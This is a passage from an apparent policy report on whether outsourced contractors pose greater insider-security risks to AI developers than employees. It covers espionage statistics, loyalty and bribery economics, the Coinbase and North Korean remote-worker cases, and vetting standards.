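Other widely quoted figures come from opinion surveys. CIO Insight's *Companies Grow More Vulnerable to Insider Threats* (2017) reports a poll of information security professionals on which users posed the biggest risk. Contractors, consultants and temps came second at 57 per cent, behind IT staff with special privileges (60 per cent) and ahead of employees (51 per cent).

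In the same poll, 49 per cent did not know whether their organisation had suffered an insider attack in the past year, so many of those who named contractors can't have been counting incidents. The groups also overlap, because a contractor who administers servers is also an IT user with special privileges. The poll is evidence of what security staff worry about, rather than of how many incidents contractors cause.

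Weiland and colleagues cite a survey by the security company RSA and a research firm in which senior executives called contractors and temporary staff the greatest internal risk. In their own collection of more than 300 cases, however, they counted 34 involving contractors, and they point out that direct employees were more often responsible.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because most organisations have far more employees than contractors, and employees would therefore commit most of the crimes even if each contractor were considerably more dangerous. If contractors committed 10 per cent of the crimes, their rate would be about twice that of employees if they made up 5 per cent of the people with access, but less than half if they made up 20 per cent. CERT's cases come from many different organisations, and nobody has counted how many contractors and employees in them had comparable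 access, so the executives might still be right.

### Dividing by the number of people

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. A share of incidents is informative only next to a share of the people who could have caused them. The quantity of interest is a ratio of two rates:

(contractor cases ÷ number of contractors) ÷ (employee cases ÷ number of employees)

A result of 1 means that the two groups offend equally often per head, and 2 means that contractors offend twice as often.

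The US government has published how many contractors hold security clearances, so the calculation can be tried with real numbers. The *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives the figures for 1 October 2013. That date falls within the period of Herbig's latest group, people who began spying between 1990 and 2015.

Of the 67 people in that group, 14 were contractors and 31 were soldiers or civil servants. The other 22 had unrelated or unknown jobs, so the comparison excludes them. Contractors account for 14 of the remaining 45 cases, or 31 per cent.

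In 2013, 5,150,379 people were eligible to see classified information: 3,738,026 government staff, including the armed forces, 1,056,309 contractors, and 356,044 people whose status the databases did not record. Excluding those of unrecorded status, contractors were 22 per cent of the eligible population and 31 per cent of the cases. Contractors look clearly worse, with 13.3 cases for every million contractors eligible in 2013, compared with 8.3 for every million government staff, a ratio of 1.6.

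But two-fifths of the eligible people did not actually have access to anything secret. Some had not needed it yet, and others no longer did. Among those with access there were 920,011 contractors and 1,850,943 government staff, which raises the contractors' share to 33 per cent and brings the ratio down to 0.9. If only people with access at the Top Secret level count, contractors look safer still:

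| People counted | Contractors' share of them | Cases per million contractors | Cases per million government staff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible | 22% | 13.3 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Those with access | 33% | 15.2 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
| Those with Top Secret access | 41% | 31.0 | 47.9 | 0.6 |

Every row uses the same 45 cases, so the change from 1.6 to 0.6 comes entirely from the choice of population. People with actual access are the better comparison in principle, since someone without access can't easily steal. But the cases match that population only loosely, because at least seven of the 45 spies held no clearance when they began and some of the others held only a Secret clearance. The last row is therefore the least reliable.

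There are also only 45 cases, so the contractors' underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 46 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). All three population shares in the table fall within that range, so whichever one is used, the data are consistent with contractors and government staff being equally likely to spy.

The figures also cover different dates, which probably understates the contractors' rate of spying. The clearance figures describe one day in 2013, after a decade of expansion, while the spies began at various points over 26 years. The Los Angeles Times' *27% of U.S. spy work is outsourced* noted in 2008 that the number of contractors had surged after 2001, so they were presumably a smaller part of the cleared population in the 1990s. If they had averaged only 10 per cent of it over the whole period, the same 14 cases would mean that contractors spied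 at about four times the rate of government staff. Later official figures do not help, because ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives only totals for the cleared population.

Contractors look better in the 83 convictions, which include 12 contractors and about 60 soldiers and civil servants. Even using the whole eligible population, the contractors' conviction rate would be about 0.7 times that of soldiers and civil servants. However, these cases go back to the 1980s, so the 2013 clearance figures fit them even less well.

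These figures are compatible with cleared contractors spying at anything from well below the rate of government staff to several times that rate, so they do not show which group is more likely to spy. They would be hard to reconcile with a very large difference, such as a tenfold one. Contractors could be slightly riskier, but the espionage record gives little support to the idea that they are far more dangerous.

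### Differences that the division does not remove

Even a better count would compare people in different jobs. In 2013, about 49 per cent of the contractors with access held it at the Top Secret level, compared with 35 per cent of the government staff. Contractors had more to steal on average, so an equal incident rate per head might mean that they were somewhat more honest given the same opportunity. Clearance level is also a crude measure of access, since one person may be able to open a handful of documents and another with the same clearance an entire archive.

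The government staff in the calculation include soldiers, who have little in common with an AI developer's engineers. Civil servants are a closer match. Herbig's latest group includes 15 civil servants and 14 contractors, but the clearance report combines civil servants with the armed forces, so a separate rate for civil servants can't be calculated.

A developer that fills one post with a series of short-term workers may see fewer people turn against it but more who were dishonest from the start. Someone who takes a job honestly needs time to turn. In 20 of the 83 defence cases, trouble at work such as a demotion or a revoked clearance contributed to the decision, and short-term workers have less time to run into such trouble. But each new hire is another chance to let in someone who took the job in order to steal. The defence cases suggest that this second kind of insider is rarer (nine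 of 83), but the government investigates defence workers before granting clearances, which may keep some of these people out.

Detection also differs. In 32 of the 83 defence cases, somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Colleagues who see each other every day can do this, but a freelancer working alone at home for a client they cannot name has nobody nearby to do it, although software may record more of what they do. Counts of known cases may therefore understate outsourced workers' share, as they probably do at AI developers. Victims also choose which cases to pursue, and we don't know how that affects the CERT figures.

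Finally, counting cases gives a petty fraud the same weight as the loss of an archive. In the five outsourcing cases for which Weiland and colleagues had figures, the average loss was $3 million and the median was $75,000. One help-desk worker cost the victim $4.7 million by ordering replacement parts and selling them on eBay.

Differences in vetting are probably the largest obstacle to applying any of these numbers to AI developers. The US government investigates both contractors and its own staff before clearing them, and many cleared contractors work full time. If the two groups behave alike, similar checks may be the reason. That would not show that 50,000 people whom outside vendors screened to varying standards are as safe as a developer's engineers. Nor would it show that they are more dangerous, since few of them have access to anything comparable to what the engineers can reach.

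Developers could produce better evidence from their own records. They would need to count the contractors and employees at each level of access, the months each person worked, and the incidents detected in each group. The reports to regulators that Delaney and colleagues propose would supply the first count.

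## Loyalty: do outsourced workers have less reason to stay honest?

The defence figures may be a poor guide to AI developers' outsourced workers, who often have much weaker ties to the company. People who want the work brought in-house expect weak ties to make these workers less loyal.

Loyalty here can mean attachment, where a worker cares about the organisation and does not want to hurt it, or having something to lose, such as a good salary or shares in the company. A person can have one without the other. An engineer who despises the company may still behave well until the shares can be sold. A freelancer may admire the company but have little to lose because the project is about to end.

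### Attachment

Researchers usually measure attachment with questionnaires about commitment or job satisfaction. They compare permanent staff with "contingent workers", a group that includes contractors and agency temps but also direct employees on fixed-term contracts.

*I can't get no job satisfaction* (Wilkin, 2013) combined 72 studies covering 237,856 people and found that contingent workers were less satisfied with their jobs than permanent employees by 0.21 standard deviations. The gap fell to 0.06 once Wilkin removed the studies with extreme results. Both gaps are small. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen contingent worker would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen permanent employee about 56% of the time with the larger gap and 52% with the smaller one, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

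Averaging across contingent workers obscures differences between types of contract. Wilkin found that agency workers were less satisfied than permanent employees, while contractors were about as satisfied as permanent employees. De Graaf-Zijl's *Job Satisfaction and Contingent Employment* (2011) followed Dutch workers over time, allowing comparison of the same person in different kinds of job. Of the three contingent arrangements in the data, only agency work was associated with lower satisfaction on average, mostly because people disliked the content of the work.

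It also matters whether people wanted a permanent job. *Job satisfaction across Europe* (Canzio, Bühlmann and Masdonati, 2022) used survey data from 27 countries and found that temporary workers who had looked for a permanent job and failed to get one tended to be less satisfied. A dermatologist who grades a chatbot's answers on free evenings may therefore be as satisfied as any employee, while a vendor's labeller who wanted a permanent job may be less satisfied.

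Satisfaction is only a rough measure of attachment. De Cuyper and De Witte also asked 656 workers about commitment and trust, and found that the effect of contract type depended on how insecure people felt in their jobs. A permanent contract may do little to strengthen attachment at a company where workers expect layoffs.

Contractors on software teams at a large transportation company rated their working environment more highly than their permanent colleagues did, but they did less, both within their assigned duties and beyond them. Supervisors considered them less loyal, obedient and trustworthy. Interviews at three organisations suggested that job design was partly responsible, because supervisors gave contractors narrow tasks and left the rest to permanent staff, who then felt overloaded. This evidence covers conduct as well as feelings and counts against contractors, but someone who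 does the minimum is not necessarily more likely to steal.

### Does attachment make people follow security rules?

Several surveys suggest that employees who feel loyal to their employer are more likely to follow its security rules. *The Influence of Employee Affective Organizational Commitment on Security Policy Attitudes* (Aurigemma and Leonard, 2015) found that emotional commitment to the organisation affected attitudes to security rules at a large US government organisation. *Autonomous Motivation and Information Security Policy Compliance* (Hong and Xu), a survey of 261 employees, found better compliance among people who were satisfied with their jobs or felt personally responsible for security. Lee, Lallie and Michaelides (2023) surveyed 206 UK employees and found that the more people felt their employer had broken its promises, the less they intended to follow its security rules.

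Not all the results are as clear. D'Arcy and Greene (2014), in *Security culture and the employment relationship as drivers of employees’ security compliance*, found that the effect of job satisfaction on intentions to comply with security rules varied with employees' position, industry and time in the job. They were surprised to find that employees who felt well supported by their organisation had weaker intentions to comply.

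All these surveys rely on self-reports, mostly of what people intend to do, and someone planning a theft is unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire. The surveys also mostly cover everyday rules, and a person who is careless about those might still refuse a bribe.

Outsourced workers rarely appear in this research. Adjei and Odei-Appiah (2025), in *Information Security Compliance Intentions*, say studies of contingent workers' compliance are scarce, and offer a theory of it but no data. Sharma and Warkentin (2019), in *Do I really belong?*, directly examined the effect of employment status.

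Adomako, Mumuni and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Drivers of Information Security Policy Compliance Among Contingent Employees*, surveyed 688 part-time lecturers, teaching assistants and other non-permanent staff at universities in Ghana. Participants rated their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale. Attitudes to the security rules strongly predicted the intention to follow them: an attitude one standard deviation more favourable went with an intention 0.59 standard deviations stronger. Five things in turn predicted attitudes:

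| Predictor of a favourable attitude | Coefficient | Effect size (f²) |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues share security knowledge | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| People who matter to the worker expect compliance | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Severe punishment | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Certain detection | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Collaboration on security | 0.27 | 0.04 |

By the usual convention, an f² of 0.02 is weak, 0.15 moderate and 0.35 strong, so each of the five has a fairly weak effect. The exact values need some caution, because the paper reports an f² of 0.38 for the effect of attitude on intention. Attitude is the only predictor of intention in the model, so its coefficient of 0.59 should give an f² of about 0.52.

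Adomako and colleagues measured intentions rather than behaviour and surveyed no permanent staff, so their results cannot show whether temporary or permanent workers are more careful. The results do suggest that temporary workers respond to being included. A developer could share security knowledge with its contractors without putting them on the payroll. Adomako and colleagues also repeat a claim that nearly half of American data breaches involve contract or temporary workers. That figure comes from a review of cloud computing literature and is far above the share CERT found among malicious insiders.

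A rough calculation suggests that attachment might explain little of any difference in honesty. Wilkin's larger gap in satisfaction is 0.21 standard deviations. Even on the generous assumption that each standard deviation of satisfaction improves compliance by half a standard deviation, contingent workers would comply about a tenth of a standard deviation less than permanent staff, a difference too small for a manager to notice. If employment makes people much more honest, it is probably because employees have more to lose.

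### Having something to lose

The standard account of this second kind of loyalty comes from two economists, Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. They were concerned with police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes, but the reasoning applies to anyone with something to sell. It uses four quantities:

- q is the chance that the worker is caught.
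- B is the bribe.
- R is the future value of the job, meaning how much better it is than the worker's next best option.
- S is any punishment beyond losing the job, expressed in money.

An honest worker keeps R. A corrupt worker who escapes notice, with probability 1 − q, keeps both R and B. One who is caught loses the job and the bribe and suffers S. On average, then, taking the bribe is worth (1 − q)(R + B) − qS. A purely self-interested person stays honest if R is at least as large as that, which simplifies to:

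q(R + S) ≥ (1 − q)B

As an invented example, suppose a criminal offers $50,000 for some files. The chance of being caught is 30 per cent and the only penalty is dismissal, so q = 0.3 and S = 0. If dismissed, a contractor near the end of a project would lose $2,000, while an employee would lose $600,000 in unvested shares. The right-hand side is 0.7 × $50,000, or $35,000, for both of them. The left-hand side is $600 for the contractor and $180,000 for the employee, so the contractor takes the bribe and the employee refuses.

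The employee has a price too. Rearranging the formula gives the largest bribe that a worker would refuse, q(R + S) ÷ (1 − q). For the employee this is about $257,000, and a higher offer would be tempting. Better detection raises the limit for both workers:

| Chance of being caught | Largest bribe the contractor refuses | Largest bribe the employee refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $222 | $66,667 |
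| 30% | $857 | $257,143 |
| 60% | $3,000 | $900,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $5,400,000 |

With detection alone, the contractor would refuse an offer of $50,000 only if the chance of being caught were above 96 per cent. If being caught also brought a fine or sentence that the contractor would pay about $31,000 to avoid, a 60 per cent chance would be enough.

These limits assume that workers who are caught have to give up the bribe. If they can hide it, the employee's limit at a 30 per cent chance of being caught falls from $257,000 to $180,000.

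An employer can also give people something to lose without paying them more overall. Becker and Stigler proposed selling the job: the worker pays a fee at the start and recovers it through higher wages, which stop if the worker is dismissed. Unvested shares have a similar effect, since the company holds back part of the pay. A hiring platform could do this with a bonus at the end of a project. If the chance of being caught were 90 per cent, a bonus of about $3,600 on top of the contractor's $2,000 would be enough to make a $50,000 bribe unattractive.

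Such schemes are dangerous because the employer profits from sacking people. Olken makes this objection to high entry fees in *Corruption Lecture 2*, his teaching slides from MIT. It would apply with some force to a platform that held back bonuses from freelancers who could do little to challenge a dismissal.

### Does better pay reduce bribery?

Hong Kong provides some of the best evidence. *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) compared 90 government departments between 1974 and 2019. When a department's average pay rose by 10 per cent, corruption convictions fell by 10 to 18 per cent within one to three years, although prosecutions fell by only 2 per cent. The link disappeared around Hong Kong's return to China in 1997, when people were unsure whether the authorities would keep enforcing anti-corruption law. It reappeared once they saw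 that enforcement had not changed.

Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries in 2010 without stepping up enforcement. Officers then took bribes less often but demanded 25 to 28 per cent more each time, and truck drivers paid more in total, according to IGC's *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?*, which draws on records of more than 2,100 truck journeys. The formula explains part of this, since a higher R has almost no effect if q is close to zero, but it does not explain why the bribes grew.

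Olken's slides also describe an experiment with village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 per cent reduced the share of funds that went missing by about 8 percentage points, to roughly 19 per cent. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork that could not justify punishment. So q has to mean the chance of being caught and punished, which may be far lower than the chance that somebody checks. A developer that records everything its contractors do but never reads the records has hardly changed q.

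These studies concern public officials, whose bribes are usually small and frequent. A single large offer for a company's secrets is a different temptation. The studies do support the idea that pay and enforcement work together, so converting contractors to employees without improving detection might achieve little.

### The Coinbase bribes

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had "bribed and recruited" a group of overseas support agents, who copied data from the systems they used to help customers (*Protecting Our Customers*, 2025). The agents could not take passwords or money, but the data helped the criminals pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into sending them funds. The criminals then demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Fortune (2025)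 reported that Coinbase expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and reimbursements.

At least some of the agents appear to have worked for an outsourcing firm. Coinbase customers sued one such firm, TaskUs, for negligence, but TaskUs said the claims had no merit. A person familiar with the incident told Fortune (2025) that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully.

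The case fits the formula well. Support agents probably had little to lose compared with what the criminals could offer. A gang hoping for $20 million could pay 20 agents $50,000 each for a twentieth of that sum. Recruiting several agents at one site may also have made each feel safer. In one version of the model in Olken's slides, the chance of being caught falls as more people become corrupt, so a workplace can shift from mostly honest to mostly dishonest.

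It is less clear that employing the agents would have stopped the gang. A support agent on Coinbase's own payroll would not have had an engineer's shares. Suppose becoming an employee had raised what each agent stood to lose from $2,000 to $30,000, again an invented figure. At a 30 per cent chance of being caught, the largest bribe an agent would refuse would rise from $857 to about $12,900, well short of $50,000. The gang could also have offered the same million dollars to a single engineer, almost four times the largest bribe the employee in the example would refuse.

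Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* says the company's own monitoring detected the agents' improper access. Coinbase dismissed those involved and referred the case for prosecution, but by then the criminals had the data. Detection deters people only if they expect it, and these agents either did not expect it or thought the money was worth the risk. Coinbase responded by opening a support centre in the United States and adding monitoring. The new centre may have given agents more to lose, but monitoring would have been useful whoever employed them.

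In another, smaller case, Coinbase confirmed that one contractor had improperly looked at the data of about 30 customers and had lost the job as a result. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* suggests that this contractor may have been bribed too, but offers no evidence.

### OpenAI's contract workers

Contract workers can be dishonest without being bribed. People Matters, citing the technology news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI removed contract workers from its training projects for using AI on tasks meant for humans. The workers, some of whom could earn up to $50 an hour, were reviewing real ChatGPT conversations and judging, among other things, whether the chatbot had been too agreeable. Those who gave the task to a chatbot were passing off its judgements as their own.

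Here the "bribe" is pay for the time saved. A worker who uses AI to finish a three-hour task in half an hour, but bills for all three hours at $50 an hour, gains $125. Someone with $2,000 of future work to lose should refuse that if the chance of being caught is above about 6 per cent. The workers who cheated may have thought the chance was lower or had less than $2,000 of work left, and some may not have seen it as cheating.

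They had some reason to think they wouldn't be caught. OpenAI reportedly barred reviewers from using AI-text detectors, because it considered them unreliable, and had reviewers look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and odd punctuation. Many honest people write like that, so reviewers who relied on such signs would sometimes have removed the wrong person.

Wrongful removals weaken the reason to be honest. If f is the chance that an honest worker loses the job anyway, the condition becomes (q − f)R + qS ≥ (1 − q)B. The value of the job now deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes dismissal more likely. With q = 0.3, raising f from 0 to 0.1 lowers the largest bribe that the contractor in the example would refuse from $857 to $571. Projects that end without warning, as Katya's first one did, have a similar effect, because workers can't keep them going by being honest.

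The OpenAI case shows that some outsourced workers break rules that matter to a model's quality. It does not show that employees would have behaved better, because nobody has reported how often OpenAI's own staff took the same shortcut on the same tasks. But an employee with valuable shares would have much more to lose, and managers who see someone's work every day might find it easier to tell who wrote it.

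### Committed contractors and disloyal employees

Some contractors have a lot to lose. A contractor who expects two more years of work at $20,000 a year more than any other client would pay has $40,000 at stake. That could easily be more than an employee with an equally good offer from a rival has at stake, because R measures how much better the current job is than the next one. The engineer xAI accused already had a job waiting at OpenAI, and Ding was building his own company, so each man's job may have been worth much less to him than his pay would suggest.

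Employees' attachment can fade too. Some of the American defence thefts stemmed from trouble at work, and Lee and colleagues' survey suggests that broken promises make employees less willing to follow security rules. Employees can also resent the work itself, as discontent in Meta's own labelling unit shows. A developer that promised contractors permanent jobs and then changed its mind might leave them more resentful than if it had promised nothing.

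Money matters much less to someone who acts from conviction. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba because she opposed American policy, would not have stopped for a larger pension. A generous salary also does not remove the pressure on a worker whose family a foreign government is threatening. In such cases, staying honest means giving up something that no reasonable amount of unvested shares would make up for.

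The value of what an employee can access may also grow faster than the employee's stake in the company. In the earlier invented example, a contracted data worker's leak does $100,000 of damage and an engineer's theft does $1 billion. Suppose a buyer would pay 1 per cent of the damage as a bribe, or $1,000 to the data worker and $10 million to the engineer. The engineer's $600,000 in shares is 300 times the data worker's $2,000 stake, but the bribe is 10,000 times larger. At a 30 per cent chance of being caught, both would accept. The engineer would refuse only if the chance of being caught were above 94 per cent, or if the company could take away about $23 million in unvested shares.

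## Vetting and supervision: who checks the worker, and who watches the work

If a large enough offer can tempt almost anyone, a developer has to rely partly on vetting to keep the wrong people out and on supervision to notice quickly when someone starts acting against it. Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and ties, both before they get access and while they have it. An employer vets and supervises its own staff, but several companies may share those tasks for a vendor's worker.

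### From application to departure

Imagine two people who are about to test the same unreleased model. One joins the developer as an employee. The other works for a subcontractor, which supplies testers to a vendor, which supplies them to the developer. Contracts vary, but the duties might typically fall like this:

| Step | Who handles it for the employee | Who handles it for the vendor's worker | What can get lost |
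|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The developer | The subcontractor | The documents and the face; the developer sees only a name |
| Background check | The developer, through a screening firm | The subcontractor or the vendor | How thorough the check was, and any doubts it raised |
| Device | The developer, which supplies a laptop | The vendor, or the worker with a home computer | What else runs on the machine, and who else uses it |
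| Training | The developer | The vendor | Whether the worker took the course |
| Monitoring | The developer | The vendor for hours and conduct, the developer for use of the model | The link between odd conduct and odd use |
| Reporting of concerns | The worker's manager or the security team | A team leader at the subcontractor | Anything a firm would rather not tell its customer |
| Removal of access | The developer | The developer, once news of the departure reaches it | Time, during which the old account still works |

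The employee's background check may be no deeper than the other tester's. The checks most technology companies buy usually cover criminal records and past jobs. According to *AI Security Priorities*, they cannot identify money troubles that would expose someone to blackmail, or worrying contacts with a foreign intelligence service. The bigger difference is who reads the results. A developer would suffer from a bad hire, so it has a reason to ask about a gap in someone's CV, whereas a subcontractor may earn its fee as soon as the person starts.

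Information also gets lost between vendors. Suppose one vendor drops a worker for copying files, and the worker then applies to a second vendor that serves the same developer. The first vendor has little reason to warn a competitor. Only the developer could spot the name, and only if it keeps a list of everyone who has worked on its projects, including the vendors' workers.

Monitoring suffers most when supervision is split between the developer and a vendor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, builds on US government guidance to combine technical records with personnel records. A pattern of resentment or conflict with colleagues often precedes some kinds of insider crime. The developer holds both sets of records for its own employees. With a vendor's worker, the developer might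 notice large downloads at midnight while the vendor knows that the same person has just lost a promotion, and neither would have enough information to act.

The American government has had the same difficulty. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists points for agencies to settle about contractor staff with security clearances, including how to monitor their computer use, how to get information their employer holds, who responds to a concern, and what happens to the records. An agency can settle these points with a designated security authority, but a developer has only its contract with the vendor, and perhaps no contract with the subcontractor.

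Even a single company can fail to cut off a departing worker's access. Prosecutors said in December 2025 that a firm supplying software to federal agencies had dismissed twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, on a video call that February. The firm cut off one brother's access but missed the other's account, and within about an hour the other brother allegedly deleted some 96 databases of government information. Both men had gone to prison for hacking a decade earlier. They were the firm's own employees, so it did not have to wait to be told they were leaving. In the example above, news of a departure would have to pass through two more companies.

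### North Koreans under false names

A permanent contract does not prove the identity of the person who signed it. For years, North Korea has sent IT workers to earn money abroad by taking remote jobs under false names. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that they bring in $250 million to $600 million a year.

In the usual method, the worker, often based in China or Russia, uses an American's identity to apply for a remote job, sometimes with an AI-generated photograph. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running alongside many others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet connection. Wages go to an account that the accomplice or the worker controls.

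Christina Chapman ran such a farm from her home in Arizona. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. The workers often came through staffing agencies and other contracting firms, so many of the companies had probably never checked them directly.

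Other North Koreans have gained access as employees. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to recognise security threats, disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer for its internal AI team. It had held four video interviews, checked references and run a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. The vetting missed the deception, but the company's monitoring detected malicious software that the new engineer began loading as soon as the laptop arrived, and its security team isolated the machine within about half an hour. KnowBe4 said it lost no data.

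Checking documents does not help if a real person lets someone else work under their name. Minh Vong, an American citizen in Maryland, got a job with a Virginia technology company that assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The head of the company interviewed him by video and had him hold up his driving licence and passport. Vong then let a man in China, whom prosecutors believe to be North Korean, do the work. He had jobs at 13 companies this way, earned more than $970,000 and was sentenced to 15 months in prison in December 2025. The deception fooled both the Virginia company, which had hired Vong as an employee, and the FAA, which saw him as a vendor's worker.

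Freelance platforms are also exposed. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who pleaded guilty in 2025, ran a website that supplied overseas workers with accounts on American hiring platforms under other people's names. Prosecutors said he had managed as many as 871 identities. An account with good reviews helps an impostor because clients may rely on the reviews instead of meeting the person.

At least one victim worked on AI. In June 2025 the Justice Department described another scheme, which had placed workers at more than 100 American companies. It said a participant had accessed export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Court papers seldom name the companies, so it is hard to know whether the large model developers were among them.

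In all these cases the work was remote. A developer would be just as exposed if it hired its data workers as remote employees but used the same video interviews and posted laptops. If it made its existing workers employees without checking them again, it might give an impostor a permanent job and wider access. Requiring people to collect their laptops in person, with identification, would stop most impostors but not someone like Vong, who could have collected the laptop himself. Catching him would have taken repeated, unannounced video calls about the work, or software that detects remote control of the machine. A developer can require any of these checks for vendors' staff too, although a visit in person is expensive for a week-long project.

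### What colleagues report

Employees who share an office are harder to impersonate, and may notice if a colleague starts to behave strangely. How much this helps depends on whether they tell anyone. In 2020 psychologists at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, tested this on 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. According to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, each employee received three LinkedIn messages from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. The researchers based the messages on real ones, and each message went further than the last.

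At most 39 per cent of such approaches were reported to the company's security staff. The researchers then interviewed people who had reported the messages and people who had not, and gave them a 109-item questionnaire. The two groups differed in attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

The experiment covered only employees at one company, so it can't show whether contractors would report less. It also didn't test what people do when a colleague behaves suspiciously. That might be harder to report than a stranger's message, because a mistaken report could harm someone they know. In the American defence cases, people who noticed worrying behaviour usually reported it, but the thief was eventually caught in every case, which probably makes reporting look more common than it is.

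Even a low reporting rate can be useful when a spy approaches several people. If each person has a 39 per cent chance of reporting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of five reports is 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92 per cent. A recruiter who works through a company's staff list therefore runs a considerable risk of being reported. Freelancers offer the same protection only if they know whom to tell. Someone like Katya, who did not know which company she was working for, could have reported an approach only to the platform, which might not have passed it on.

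### Rules that tie checks to access

Vetting need not depend on who employs a person. In American classified work, the government decides whether contractor staff may hold a clearance, using the same criteria as for its own officials. The National Insider Threat Task Force points out that the federal standards for insider threat programmes count contract personnel as "employees".

The employing firms have duties of their own under Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations, where "contractor" means the firm. *§ 117.7 Procedures* (eCFR) requires each firm to run an insider threat programme, led by a named senior official, that gathers and reports signs of possible threats. The firm's top manager at the site is accountable for security and cannot delegate that accountability. The firm must inspect itself at least once a year, and the manager must certify in writing that it has done so.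 Government reviewers also visit, sometimes without notice.

Several provisions address the gaps in the table above. Firms must hand over personnel and supervisors' files when the government investigates someone. Contractor staff working in a government building follow the host's procedures for classified information, and they can take a concern to a government hotline if they do not trust their employer with it. eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* requires both the firm and its cleared staff to report signs of an insider threat.

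A developer could write much of this into its contracts, including the named official, the yearly inspection and the duty to share files, but it would not have the government's powers. *AI Security Priorities* describes how clearance investigations examine a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and mental health treatment. Applicants who lie can face legal penalties. The paper recommends adapting such investigations for people with access to sensitive AI systems, whether employees or contractors, but warns that overly restrictive rules could slow research and put off talented applicants.

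Thiergart and colleagues try to get as close to a security clearance as a private company can. Their draft assigns every position one of five levels according to its access to the most capable models and to critical systems. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the company also interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Anyone who starts work before the checks are complete needs extra safeguards in the meantime.

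People with more access also sign stricter conditions. At the lower levels they accept confidentiality and monitoring. The third level adds limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts, the fourth adds notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions after the person leaves. For outside firms that develop critical components, the guidance behind the draft suggests getting a list of everyone authorised to do the work and allows for a review of who owns the firm.

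These levels depend on access, but they would still burden some outsourced workers more. A freelancer with three clients can't easily accept limits on second jobs. Someone who works two months at a time would usually leave before the first rescreening. If each new vendor starts again with a basic check, that person might go through many basic checks in a few years without ever having a deep one.

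Deep checks are also practical only for small groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 50,000 data workers are dishonest, and that a check flags 80 per cent of the dishonest and 2 per cent of the honest. It would flag 40 dishonest people and 999 honest ones, and miss ten dishonest people. Someone would have to investigate all 1,039 people flagged, of whom about one in 26 would be dishonest. Among 200 people with access to the weights, the same check would wrongly flag about four, and the security team could interview all of them properly. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even their checks would be enough against a major state, and say that developers may need the government's help. Delaney and colleagues also warn that foreign agents can get past world-class vetting.

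The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It calls for background checks on "employees and contractors" who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to the weights of an unreleased model or to the systems that control that access. Developers also promise to train people to recognise and report insider threats, to test the integrity of their personnel periodically, and to review at least every six months who is authorised to access the weights. A developer that uses other measures must explain to the EU's AI Office how they achieve the same aim.

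The code treats employees and contractors alike, but it covers only a narrow group. A tester who chats with an unreleased model does not have read or write access to its weights, so the requirement would probably not have applied to most of the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms. The list of required measures also does not specify what a background check must include, so a search for criminal records might be enough.

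Developers do not have to sign the code, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those that do not follow it must show in other ways that they comply with the law. The AI Office can request technical documents and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The American equivalent is a looser, voluntary accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the internal controls monitor the models rather than staff, for example to stop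 a model from hacking into systems or helping someone make chemical weapons.

The companies have promised to put minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027. The milestones reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* again concern how models behave, and include nothing on vetting employees or contractors. The standards could still cover personnel, but nothing announced by early December 2026 requires them to.

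### Why a developer may keep its distance

Employment law is one reason a developer might not train, watch and check a vendor's staff as closely as its own, even if it can. American labour law can treat a company as a joint employer of another firm's workers if it controls their work. The company may then have to bargain with the workers' union and share responsibility for violations of their labour rights. Good supervision includes training people, telling them how to work and judging the results, which are also signs of control.

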